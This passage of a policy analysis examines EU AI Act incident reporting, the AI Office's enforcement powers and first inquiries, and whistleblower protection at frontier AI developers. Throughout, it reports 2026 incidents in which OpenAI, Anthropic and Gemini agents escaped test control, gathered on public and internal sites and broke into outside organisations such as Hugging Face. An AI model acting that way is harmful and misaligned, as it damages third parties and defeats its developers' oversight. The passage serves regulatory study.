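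The Commission did not say when it received the report. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* called the timing "the whole question", because the Act requires a report without undue delay. If OpenAI shut the agents down on 22 June, someone at the company knew about them eleven weeks before Regnier spoke. A report sent in early July would suggest that the company's procedures worked, while one sent after Reuters started asking questions would suggest that publicity prompted it.

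Independent researchers soon reported that OpenAI's agents had also targeted RubyGems, an online software library, in May and had tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the site for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm any attempt to exploit flaws. The Commission told Euractiv that it knew of the incident but had received no formal report. Euractiv inferred that OpenAI might be interpreting "serious incident" narrowly.

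On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with reports on six cases from the previous six months. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that the company also introduced a process for staff to report such problems internally. The framework does not require harm, so it covers behaviour that the Act's definition misses. But it is voluntary, and OpenAI can change it. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, told Nolan that the law should require companies to make such incidents public, whichever company was responsible.

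### Does disclosure discipline a board?

Supporters of disclosure rules hope the rules will also change how companies make decisions. An executive who has to explain a release to a regulator in writing may think harder about it, and a board may ask more questions if it knows the regulator will hear of an accident.

The immediate problem with this hope is that the reports go to the AI Office, and neither Commitment 7 nor Commitment 9 requires a company to show its directors a Model Report or an incident report. Helen Toner said OpenAI's board learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and a board in that position could still hear of a release after the AI Office does. A board committee that oversees risk under Commitment 8 can ask for the reports, but only if it knows they exist.

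An incident report also depends on somebody recognising that the model was involved, because the Code's deadlines run from the moment the company becomes aware of this. No deadline could have started during the months when Anthropic did not know of its incidents, or before OpenAI traced the Hugging Face breach to its own agents.

Someone must then classify the event correctly. OpenAI's on-call staff misjudged how serious the 27 June alarm was. OpenAI labelled the wiki case misalignment, which placed it among the research findings, for which the Code sets no deadline. That label may have been reasonable, but OpenAI chose it and was also the company that had to report.

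Finally, word of an incident has to reach someone with the authority to report it, which did not happen at OpenAI in late May. The Code does not specify whose knowledge counts as the company's. If an engineer's knowledge is enough, the deadline could pass before any executive has heard of the incident, but if only an executive's knowledge counts, a company benefits from keeping its executives uninformed. The AI Office should settle this before it needs to enforce a deadline.

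OpenAI may not have been well prepared for any of these steps. In November 2025, three months after the reporting duty began to apply, the Future of Life Institute (2025) found no information about a framework at the company for reporting serious incidents.

Outsiders can make up for some of this. After the story of the German wiki broke, volunteers kept finding more sites where agents had gathered, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). The Code lists monitoring public forums as one way a company may track its models after release, and Hennis noted that this could have found the wiki. But volunteers can search only what agents leave in public, so they could not have seen the message board inside OpenAI's network.

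Disclosure rules probably help most once a company suspects that something is wrong. An employee who wants to report an incident can then cite a legal duty and a deadline, which is stronger than a moral objection alone. A company must also report when it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model was involved, so executives cannot properly wait until every question is answered. In 2026, these rules might have strengthened the position of the investigators at OpenAI who, according to Reuters, wanted a wider inquiry and met resistance. The rules would have done little about the events of May and June, when hardly anyone in authority knew there was anything to report.

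### Reporting and candour

Mandatory reporting can also make people less frank. An engineer who expects a regulator to read an analysis of what went wrong may write it more cautiously, or leave it to the lawyers. A company may also prefer not to investigate thoroughly, since it cannot report problems it has not found. Arnold and Llerena warn that companies have a reason to skip risk assessments or do them badly if a duty to report depends on those assessments and the law sets no minimum standard for them. The AI Act reduces this danger by separately requiring state-of-the-art evaluations, and the Code requires signatories to investigate the causes of serious incidents. But the AI Office would find it much harder to prove that an investigation was half-hearted than that a report was late.

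Voluntary disclosure has a similar problem. Arnold and Llerena observe that companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that keep quiet. In 2026, for example, the AI Office found the documents volunteered by OpenAI and Anthropic insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). A competitor that had hidden similar incidents might have received no request. This is a good argument for requiring every company to report, because honest companies would then no longer stand out.

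Deciding how much companies should have to report is harder. In November 2025 the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, urged the Commission to limit reporting to serious harm. A regulator with few staff can miss an important report among hundreds of trivial ones. But if companies report only after serious harm, the regulator gets little warning. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) uses a broader definition of an incident that includes events which could have caused harm but did not.

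The Code partly addresses this. It defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. A near miss does not require its own incident report, but if it seriously weakens the company's reasons for considering a model's risks acceptable, the company has to update its Model Report and send the new version to the AI Office. The AI Office could plausibly have learned about the wiki this way, without anybody having to argue that it was a serious incident. But this would again have depended on how much OpenAI thought the episode mattered.

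Arnold and Llerena suggest making reporting less threatening by letting companies send a short notice first and the details later, take longer over less urgent cases, and in some circumstances submit anonymous or combined reports. The Code already allows reporting in stages, and the AI Office must keep what it receives confidential. American aviation goes further by letting pilots report their own mistakes to NASA, which has no power to punish them. The aviation regulator normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it promptly. The AI Act has no equivalent for AI companies, which must send their incident reports to the same office that investigates them.

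## Supervision and sanctions: the AI Office's powers and first cases

The AI Office, which receives companies' incident reports, can also demand documents, test models and order changes. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that do not comply. By early December it had used only the mildest of its binding powers, the request for information, and had found no company in breach.

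Article 88 gives the Commission sole authority to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, and the AI Office enforces them on its behalf. EU data protection law relies instead on 27 national authorities, some of which are understaffed and apply the rules inconsistently. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) argues that central enforcement avoids the delays caused by relying on national authorities. Central enforcement also means that a company like OpenAI gains nothing by setting up in the most lenient member state.

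### The powers in order of severity

| Article | Power | Condition for using it | Known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | The Scientific Panel alerts the AI Office to a risk | The panel suspects a concrete risk at EU level, or thinks a model belongs in the systemic-risk class | None |
| 91 | The Commission requests documents and information | It needs them to assess compliance | Requests from August onwards |
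| 92 | The Commission evaluates a model and demands access to it | The information is insufficient, or the Commission is investigating a systemic risk | None |
| 93 | The Commission requires measures, up to withdrawal or recall, or makes a company's own commitments binding | The measures are necessary and appropriate | None |
| 101 | The Commission fines the company | The company broke the rules intentionally or negligently | None |

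The Scientific Panel consists of 60 independent experts, most of them academics. The European Commission announced their appointment on 1 June 2026 in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). An alert from the panel has to give reasons, and the Commission may respond with any of its other powers but does not have to. If the panel needs information from a company for its own work, it can also ask the Commission to request it. These powers give people outside the Commission a formal way to raise a danger that officials have missed or would prefer not to act on.

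Requests for information are the basis for everything that follows. According to the legal text on the European Commission's *Article 91* page, they can cover the documents that Articles 53 and 55 require a company to write and "any additional information" necessary to assess compliance. This additional information matters more for internal governance. For example, no rule requires a company to keep minutes of a meeting about whether to stop a test, but any that exist could show whether the company took the risk seriously. Each request must state its purpose and set a deadline. The people legally authorised to represent the company must answer it. They may use lawyers, but the company remains responsible if the answer is wrong or incomplete.

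If the answers are not enough, the Commission can test the model itself or appoint outside experts. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, lets the Commission request much more access than any customer gets. This may include the source code, the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network), the computers it runs on and every level of access that the company's own employees have. The Commission can also require the company to switch off any logging of the testers' activity, so that the company cannot see which weaknesses they are investigating.

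The experts have to be independent of the company, which may be difficult in such a small field. The Commission must consider any contracts between an expert and an AI provider over at least the previous 12 months. The European Commission's published list of Scientific Panel members includes Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of Apollo Research. In November, OpenAI announced that Apollo would be one of four organisations evaluating its models from inside the company. The Commission would have to weigh that before asking Hobbhahn to evaluate an OpenAI model.

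Article 93 allows the Commission to require a company to comply with its obligations, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In the Act as adopted in 2024, the Commission can order a company to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation under Article 92 has raised serious and substantiated concern, so it cannot order a particular safeguard based only on news reports of an accident. If the company offers commitments during talks with the AI Office and they address the risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and take no further action. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle cases by promising to change their behaviour, without a formal finding against them.

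The implementing regulation also lets the Commission act faster in urgent cases, by ordering interim measures before it opens proceedings. These can include a ban on making a model available on the market. The Commission needs only a provisional finding that the company has broken the Act and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. This is the only power that seems designed to stop a launch, but it may be vulnerable to legal challenge. Article 101 authorises the Commission to adopt detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards for cases that could end in a fine, and a company could argue that a power to block a product goes well beyond that.

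### How large a fine can be

According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, a fine may not exceed €15 million or 3% of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million, so a start-up with €20 million in sales could in theory be fined three quarters of its turnover. Above €500 million, the 3% limit applies, and a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Christoph puts the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, at more than €9 billion.

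These are ceilings, and actual fines may be much lower. The Commission has to consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement and keep the fine proportionate. It must also consider any commitments the company has made under a code of practice.

For any company with annual sales above €500 million, the maximum fine equals about 11 days of sales. A company in a close race might accept that fine to release a model a month early. Losing the European market would cost more. If a company makes a fifth of its sales in the EU, withdrawing all its models there for two months would reduce its sales by slightly more than the largest possible fine.

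Under Article 101, companies that ignore a Commission request for information or deny access to a model face the same maximum fine as those that breach the Act's other rules, 3% of turnover or €15 million. Christoph gives a lower ceiling for these failures, 1% or €7.5 million, which probably comes from Article 99, which covers other parts of the Act. The lower tier in Article 99 applies to giving misleading information to national authorities or to the bodies that certify high-risk systems, according to *CHAPTER XII*, an extract published by the law firm Hannes Snellman.

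If the fine for refusing to hand over evidence were capped at 1%, a company that had committed a serious breach could save money by refusing. Under the actual rule, the fine for refusing can be as high as the fine for the breach.

### From compliance dialogues to formal requests

The duties on general-purpose models applied for a year before the Commission could enforce them. During that year, the AI Office held what it calls technical compliance dialogues, which are informal talks between officials and companies about how to meet the rules. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes these dialogues as "a first tool of choice" and says the AI Office would continue and probably intensify them after August. Formal powers are for cases that the dialogues do not resolve.

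Engineers may well speak more openly in an informal meeting than in response to a formal demand, and a regulator new to the field can learn a lot from them. But before August 2026 a company could decline to cooperate. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reported that the AI Office and its outside evaluators had struggled for months to access some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos. The informal dialogues also gave the EU no early warning of that summer's worst incident. Brando Benifei complained that an agent had broken into another company's systems "and we learned of it from a corporate blog".

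The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The letters were titled "Simple request for information", which Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, considered misleading. The phrase resembles a term from EU competition law, where a company can decline to answer a simple request without penalty and risks a fine only if it gives a false answer. Article 101 of the AI Act is stricter, at least on its face, because it allows fines for failing to comply with a request under Article 91.

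Accounts of who received these letters differ. According to Mätzler, providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about Article 55. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the requests went to more than 30 companies, most of them not yet in informal contact with the AI Office. But according to Constantin, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said on 9 October that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world.

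Thirty companies cannot all be making the most advanced models, since the Code's drafters expected only 5 to 15 providers of models with systemic risk. The most likely explanation is that there were two sets of letters. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier described two strands, one about safety and security and the other mainly about copyright and transparency. The first would suit the few leading developers Virkkunen had in mind, and the second would suit the longer list of companies the AI Office barely knew.

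Virkkunen named security, outside evaluation, and how companies monitor the use of their models as topics in the safety strand. The security questions include containment. If asked in June, OpenAI and Anthropic would presumably both have said that their test environments were secure.

### The inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission's tone hardened on 11 September, a week after the public learned about the German-language wiki. Asked about OpenAI's agents, Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models. Cornelißen noted that the Commission had not previously mentioned recalls publicly in connection with particular incidents. The threat did not quite fit the Hugging Face incident, because the prototype that did most of the damage there was never on the market. The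 Commission could still use these powers against the companies' released models if it found that they carried similar risks.

It was not yet clear whether either company had received a formal request. The Commission said only that it was in close contact with both.

On 9 October the Scientific Panel, under its new chair Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, held a special meeting about incidents in which developers had lost control of their models. It also discussed whether people can still monitor what models are doing, and the prospect of self-improving AI systems. The panel could have issued an alert after the meeting, but none has become public. The Commission already knew about the incidents, so an alert would mainly have put pressure on it to act.

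Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the agents that had hacked outside organisations. The AI Office had sent both companies formal requests because their voluntary documents were insufficient.

The reported dates seem to conflict. Mätzler dates the first formal requests to 24 August, while Stanciuc, relaying a Bloomberg report, writes that the Commission sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic in October. Both can be right if the August letters were a general check on compliance and the later ones concerned the incidents. The questions support this reading. According to Bloomberg's sources, the Commission asked for more detail about the breaches and whether they had affected any EU-based organisations, which would make little sense in a letter to 30 companies. The later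 requests must have gone out by 14 October, when Euronews reported them, but the companies may have received them somewhat earlier.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month or in January. A spokesperson responded that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

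Journalists have called what is happening an investigation since October, and in the ordinary sense it is one. In the legal sense, proceedings under the implementing regulation have not begun. The steps are as follows:

1. The Commission gathers information, which it can do without opening a case.
2. It opens proceedings that may lead to a fine.
3. It sends the company its preliminary findings. The company can then see the evidence and has at least 21 days to reply in writing.
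4. It either fines the company or closes the case. It can reopen a closed case later, for instance if the company misled it.
5. The company can go to the Court of Justice of the EU, which may cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

In early December both companies were at the first step. Even opening proceedings would not mean that either had broken the law, and many EU investigations end without a fine.

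If the Commission opens a case, its main obstacle will be the Act's exemption for research and testing before release. The people who spoke to Bloomberg suggested getting around this by treating the incidents as evidence of a failure to assess risks. The Commission would then not have to prove that the Act covers an escaped prototype. It could argue, for example, that OpenAI should have assessed how GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model involved in the breach, might behave in such a test. This approach seems sounder, although legal experts doubt that the Act covers tests at all.

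Timing is another, less discussed problem. The breach at Hugging Face took place in July, when the duties already applied but the Commission could not yet impose fines. EU law generally does not allow a penalty for conduct that carried none at the time. The Commission would have a stronger case for fining failures that lasted into August, such as an inadequate risk assessment left uncorrected or an overdue incident report.

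The Commission has five years from the day the conduct ends to impose a fine, according to the text of the regulation in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). Each formal step, even a request for information or an invitation to a dialogue, restarts the five-year period, up to a total of ten years.

The reports name only OpenAI and Anthropic, although Google has disclosed similar break-ins by a Gemini model. Google may have given the AI Office better answers. But if the Commission pursues only two of the three companies, it will need to explain why.

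### Does the AI Office have enough people?

Published figures for the AI Office's staff differ mostly because they describe different parts of it. A Commission official told Soares (2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*) that the office had 145 people in six teams, including 38 in AI safety and 34 in regulation and compliance. The Next Web counted 36 in the unit that evaluates the most advanced models. *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández) reports that Virkkunen had earlier told a member of Parliament that the AI safety unit had more than 40 people, out of more than 140 in total. The figures of 38, 36 and more than 40 seem to refer to the same unit, and staff turnover or a different way of counting would explain the gap.

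If the safety unit has 38 people and supervises 5 to 15 providers, it has three to eight officials per company. The officials have to read Model Reports, follow up incidents, run or commission evaluations, and keep up with models that change every few months. Most of them have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, which suits them to the incidents of 2026. A thorough investigation of one company could still occupy much of the unit.

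Five members of Parliament from different political groups warned the Commission in May that the office's resources did not match its tasks. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, but these depend on the EU's 2027 budget. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited by Christoph, recommended at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone.

The AI Office can get some expert help from the Scientific Panel, its lead scientific adviser (Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford) and specialised firms under contract. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 10 September, according to Cornelißen. Outside experts can find a flaw in a model, but officials still have to decide whether the flaw amounts to a breach and defend that decision in court.

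The Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act in July 2026, added to the AI Office's workload. It postponed the duties on high-risk AI systems but did not change the Commission's powers over general-purpose models or the date those powers take effect. It also made the AI Office responsible for AI systems built on a model from the same company, and for those built into very large online platforms and search engines. For example, the office now supervises both ChatGPT and the models it runs on. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) confirms that for such systems the office also enforces the bans on certain uses of AI and the rules on labelling AI-generated content.

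Having one regulator supervise both the model and the product prevents a company from telling one authority that a danger lies in the model and another that it lies in the product. But the AI Office took on these tasks just as it needed its staff for its first investigations.

### The precedent of the Digital Services Act

The closest precedent for how the Commission might proceed is the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, which the Commission also enforces directly against the largest companies. Its duties for those companies began to apply in August 2023. Within months the Commission opened formal proceedings against X, and later against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta. It fined none of them in the first year. Christoph nevertheless thinks the early cases made a difference, because platforms that might have treated the law as a formality saw the Commission ask detailed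 questions and publish preliminary findings.

So far the AI Office has kept a pace similar to the Commission's under the Digital Services Act (DSA). The Commission opened its case against X in December 2023, about four months after the DSA's duties began to apply, and a case against OpenAI or Anthropic in December 2026 would come four months after the AI Office gained its powers. But the Commission took two years to fine X, in December 2025, even though the DSA team had more staff than the AI Office and long experience of competition cases. Frontier AI developers release several generations of models in two years, so a decision that took that long would concern models that hardly anyone still used.

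US political pressure could also slow the Commission down, since nearly all the leading AI developers are American. In July 2026, after the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under another digital law, President Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would face serious consequences. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, feared that Washington would treat enforcement of the AI Act as another attack on US commercial interests.

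Dozens of researchers and campaign groups wrote to the Commission before August, urging it to use its powers early. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit that helped organise the letter, thought the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years". By that standard the Commission has made a moderate start. It sent requests promptly and followed up when the voluntary answers were poor, but after four months it had not ordered any company to change anything.

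### Which powers reach decisions inside the company

Most of the AI Office's powers concern models. The Office can learn from an evaluation that a model is good at breaking into computers, but not why OpenAI's on-call staff advised against stopping the test on 27 June. A recall removes a dangerous product but leaves in place the people and procedures that produced it.

Of the Commission's powers, requests for information can reveal the most about how a company makes decisions. The Commission could ask OpenAI for the emails in which two employees reportedly warned executives about unmonitored tests, and for the executives' replies. It would have to explain why it needed them to assess compliance with the Act, but a warning about monitoring is plainly relevant to whether a company assessed and reduced its risks. If OpenAI left such emails out of its answer, it would risk a fine for the omission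 alone.

This power is limited because the company does the searching. Under the DSA, the Commission can inspect a company's offices and interview people who agree to talk. Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act give it neither power over providers of general-purpose models. If the AI Office doubts an answer, it can ask again or rely on an employee to come forward through its whistleblower channel. In failures like those of 2026, the dispute is mostly about who knew what and when, so interviews would probably be more useful than access to the model's weights.

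Fines also depend on internal decisions, although the company pays them whoever made the decision. The Commission can impose one only if the company acted "intentionally or negligently", so it has to look at what people at the company knew or should have known. An executive who reads a warning and lets the tests continue makes negligence easier to prove. This gives a company a reason to deal with warnings properly, but it also gives executives a reason to avoid receiving them in writing.

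The most promising way to change a company's decision-making is probably for the Commission to accept voluntary commitments from it under Article 93 and make them binding. For example, OpenAI's new rule that staff pause an activity after the most serious alerts is only company policy, which OpenAI can drop at any time. If OpenAI offered the rule as a commitment and the Commission made it binding, a breach would allow the Commission to reopen the case. A company could also commit to giving its risk executive the power to stop a test, which the Code of Practice does not require.

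The Commission could not easily impose such arrangements on a company that refused, because Article 55 requires companies to reduce systemic risks but lets them choose how. A company facing a large fine or the loss of the European market may still offer substantial commitments voluntarily. Christoph also sees a danger that the AI Office will accept vague assurances to close its first cases quickly. A useful commitment would have to name the person who can stop a test and require the company to keep records, so that the AI Office could check afterwards whether that person had been able to act.

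### Do headlines set the priorities?

Some critics worry that the Commission is concentrating on the wrong risks. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, argued in August that enforcement "should not be headline-driven". Bertuzzi's *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* quotes her as urging the Commission not to spend all its resources on cyberattacks and loss of control, and to ask whether companies have properly considered fundamental rights and risks to society. A model that discriminates against job applicants, for instance, may harm far more people than an agent that vandalises a wiki, even though no single case will make the news.

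The Commission's record since then partly supports this. The Scientific Panel's special meeting was about loss of control, the reported inquiry is about hacking, and all three topics Virkkunen listed concern safety and security. The AI Office has not looked only at dramatic risks, since the second set of requests is about copyright and transparency, but these are not the same as discrimination or privacy.

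The best defence of these priorities is that only the AI Office can supervise frontier models for risks like loss of control across the EU. Data protection authorities and equality bodies already deal with many violations of fundamental rights, and national authorities will enforce much of the Act's regime for high-risk systems, such as recruitment tools. A unit of 38 people has to choose, and it makes sense to start with the work that nobody else can do. But this defence is weaker than it would have been a year earlier, because the Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028. Until then, some of the Act's intended protection against discrimination by AI systems does not apply.

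Touzet, who wants the AI Office to concentrate on the few most capable developers, shares some of the worry about headlines. Touzet thought cyber risks were a reasonable place to start, but that the AI Office should not neglect biological risks just because no visible accident had yet drawn attention to them. The same applies to internal governance. The companies now under scrutiny are those whose failures became public, and a developer with equally poor procedures but better luck may have received only a general questionnaire from the AI Office.

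## Protection for staff who report problems

The AI Office cannot search a frontier AI developer's offices or make its staff answer questions, so it may never learn of an internal failure unless an employee reports it. Outsiders can test a released model, but they cannot see whether an executive ignored a warning or a test continued after an alarm. Apart from OpenAI's own account, most public information about who knew what at the company in 2026 comes from insiders who spoke to the New York Times and Reuters.

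Those insiders took a risk. A company can dismiss an employee who talks or sue them for breach of confidentiality, and few other frontier AI developers could hire them. Whistleblowing law is meant to reduce that risk. It must specify whom it protects, what they may report and to whom, how much they have to prove, and what they get if the employer retaliates. An employee who falls outside the law on one of these points may get no protection, even if the law is generous on the others.

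Insiders' reports have proved valuable in other industries. In a guide to the EU rules on a website run by the Future of Life Institute, Koivula and Koch point to the whistleblower programme of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which has led to more than $6.3 billion in penalties since 2010. Unlike the AI Office, however, the SEC pays informants rewards.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

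In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Employees who refused to sign, or who signed and broke the agreement, risked losing their vested equity (the stake in the company they had already earned), which for some was worth millions of dollars.

Altman responded that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents that contained such provisions and carried his signature. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity, and released them from the promise unless the company had made the same promise to them.

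This left open whether the agreements had been legal. In July 2024, lawyers for "one or more anonymous and confidential" whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. The SEC's job is to protect investors rather than prevent AI accidents, but its rules forbid companies from stopping people from reporting to it. According to The Decoder's *Whistleblowers urge swift SEC action against OpenAI's alleged employee silencing tactics*, the complaint alleged that OpenAI made employees give up any whistleblower reward and get permission before going to the authorities. Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs* adds that the ban on criticism had no exception for disclosures to the SEC.

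Senator Chuck Grassley (2024) also wrote to OpenAI that summer to ask whether the company had removed the restrictions, how often employees had asked to give information to federal authorities, and how any SEC investigations had ended. More than two years later, the SEC does not appear to have announced any outcome.

The threat could keep former employees quiet even if OpenAI never carried it out. A former employee had to weigh a possible loss of millions against an uncertain public benefit, and could not easily ask others for advice because the agreement was secret.

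### The rules compared

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019) is the main European law protecting people who report breaches of EU law. From 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act applies the directive to breaches of the Act. Measure 8.3 of the *Code of Practice* adds a voluntary standard for companies that sign the code.

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, created the state's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and added whistleblower rules to its labour law. A U.S. Senate bill, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, would protect AI workers across the country.

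| | EU Directive, through Article 87 | Measure 8.3 of the Code | California's SB 53 | Proposed federal Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it protects | Staff, contractors, directors, shareholders, job applicants and former staff | Anyone who learned the information through work for the company | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees and contractors, current and former |
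| What they may report | Breaches of the AI Act and conduct that defeats its purpose | Systemic risks from the company's models | Danger from a catastrophic risk; breaches of the state's frontier AI law | Breaches of federal law; a poor response to a serious danger; security gaps that could let someone steal advanced AI |
| To whom | The company, national authorities or EU bodies; in some cases the public | The authorities | Managers, colleagues with power to investigate, the state attorney general, federal authorities | Managers, colleagues with power to act, regulators, law enforcement, Congress |
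| After retaliation | Full compensation under national law | Nothing the employee can claim directly | Court orders and legal costs, on top of other state remedies | Reinstatement, double back pay and damages |
| Status in 2026 | In force for AI Act breaches since 2 August | Voluntary | In force since January | In a Senate committee as of June |

Under all of these rules, employees need only reasonable grounds for believing the information they report, not proof that it is correct. An honest engineer who misreads a test result therefore does not lose protection because an investigation later finds nothing wrong.

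### What Article 87 adds

Article 87 is a single sentence, which the Digital Omnibus left unchanged (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The Directive behind it is broad and protects directors, including non-executive ones. This could matter in a dispute like OpenAI's in 2023, when outside directors suspected that the chief executive was withholding information. SB 53 protects only employees, and the federal bill covers employees and contractors, so an outside director would probably get no protection from either.

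The Directive also covers conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without breaking its wording. If a company described a long internal rollout as a "test" to stay outside the AI Act, an employee might be able to report that as a breach.

A worker may go straight to the authorities without telling the company first. The Directive protects public disclosure only in certain circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act in time or when the worker reasonably believes there is an imminent danger to the public. If the employer punishes the worker after a report, the court presumes that the report was the reason, and the employer has to justify its decision.

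No contract can remove these rights. An agreement like OpenAI's could not have stopped someone covered by the Directive from reporting a breach of the AI Act to a regulator. It might still have discouraged them from criticising the company's safety culture in a newspaper, because the Directive protects only reports of breaches.

The Directive's main weakness is that it depends on 27 national laws. All member states had adopted one by July 2025, but Koivula and Koch cite a 2024 Commission report that found several of these laws inadequate, including in what they let people report and how well they protect those who do. Unlike some other EU laws, the AI Act refers to the Directive without adding itself to the Directive's list of covered laws. A national law that merely copied the old list might therefore not mention AI.

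The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) supports insiders at AI companies. Its *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) makes a sensible argument that the AI Act is product safety law, which the Directive already covered. If courts agree, workers had protection even before August 2026. But a worker who relied on this argument would risk their career if courts disagreed.

### The AI Office's channel

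The AI Office opened its own reporting channel in November 2025. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, people with a professional connection to a provider can anonymously send documents in any EU language and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) notes that shareholders and members of management bodies can use it as well as employees and contractors.

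AIWI, which gave the AI Office limited advice on the channel's policies, says that three staff members receive all the reports and need the whistleblower's consent before they share identifying information with third parties. The office has promised to confirm receipt within seven days and to report back, normally within three months and at most within six. That may be quick for an investigation, but problems at a frontier AI developer can escalate faster. OpenAI's agents went from their first alarm to breaking into Hugging Face in about two weeks.

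The channel accepts some reports that the Directive does not protect. AIWI quotes the AI Office as welcoming information about activities that "could endanger fundamental rights, health, or public trust", whether or not they breach the Act. An employee who reports a lawful but dangerous practice can expect confidentiality, but may have no claim if the employer identifies them, which may be easy in a small team.

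### An engineer in San Francisco

Suppose an engineer in San Francisco believes that an unreleased model could escape its test environment and attack a power grid. The company has broken no law. Of the existing rules, only SB 53 is likely to give the engineer enforceable protection, and only under fairly strict conditions.

SB 53 handles the two hardest facts of the case well. Its whistleblower rules cover dangers as well as legal breaches, and they apply to a company's development and use of a model even if the model is unreleased.

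When a reported danger breaks no law, California's SB 53 protects only employees responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. A member of the safety team would qualify, but an engineer who maintains the training servers and notices something alarming in the logs might not. An engineer who didn't qualify would have to rely on California's older whistleblower law, which protects reports of legal violations.

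The danger must also be very large. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. An attack on a power grid could well meet that test. The two OpenAI employees who reportedly warned executives that nobody was properly monitoring tests would have had a harder case. They could have argued that an unmonitored model with hacking skills might cause damage on that scale, but the danger must be "specific and substantial", and OpenAI could have answered that a general complaint about monitoring was too vague.

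The law also excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activity. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* objects that lawful activity can be dangerous too, citing nuclear weapons tests in Nevada. An engineer who reports concerns about a lawful military use of the model could therefore lose protection, however great the danger.

Finally, SB 53 protects an engineer who reports to a manager, California's attorney general or a federal authority, but it does not list journalists or foreign regulators. Reporting only to the EU's AI Office would therefore be a mistake for an engineer who wants California's protection, even though the Office's staff may understand the problem better than the attorney general's staff.

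Some of these dangers would also break California law, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework covering internal use of their models and to comply with it. Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that any employee, whatever their job, is protected when reporting a violation of these rules. The server engineer would therefore be protected if the company had promised to isolate such models and did not, but only the safety team would be protected if the company had kept a promise that was too weak.

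European law would do little to protect an engineer in California who reports a problem. Koivula and Koch explain that the protection applies only if EU law governs the working relationship, which it does not for an ordinary Californian job. The engineer could still use the AI Office's reporting channel, but would have to rely on its confidentiality for protection.

A colleague in Dublin with an Irish contract would be better placed. The Directive requires only that the employee have reasonable grounds to believe the information falls within its scope. Since lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers unreleased models, an employee could reasonably believe that it does, even if a court later decided otherwise. Koivula and Koch, however, consider it unclear whether risks that arise only from internal deployment qualify.

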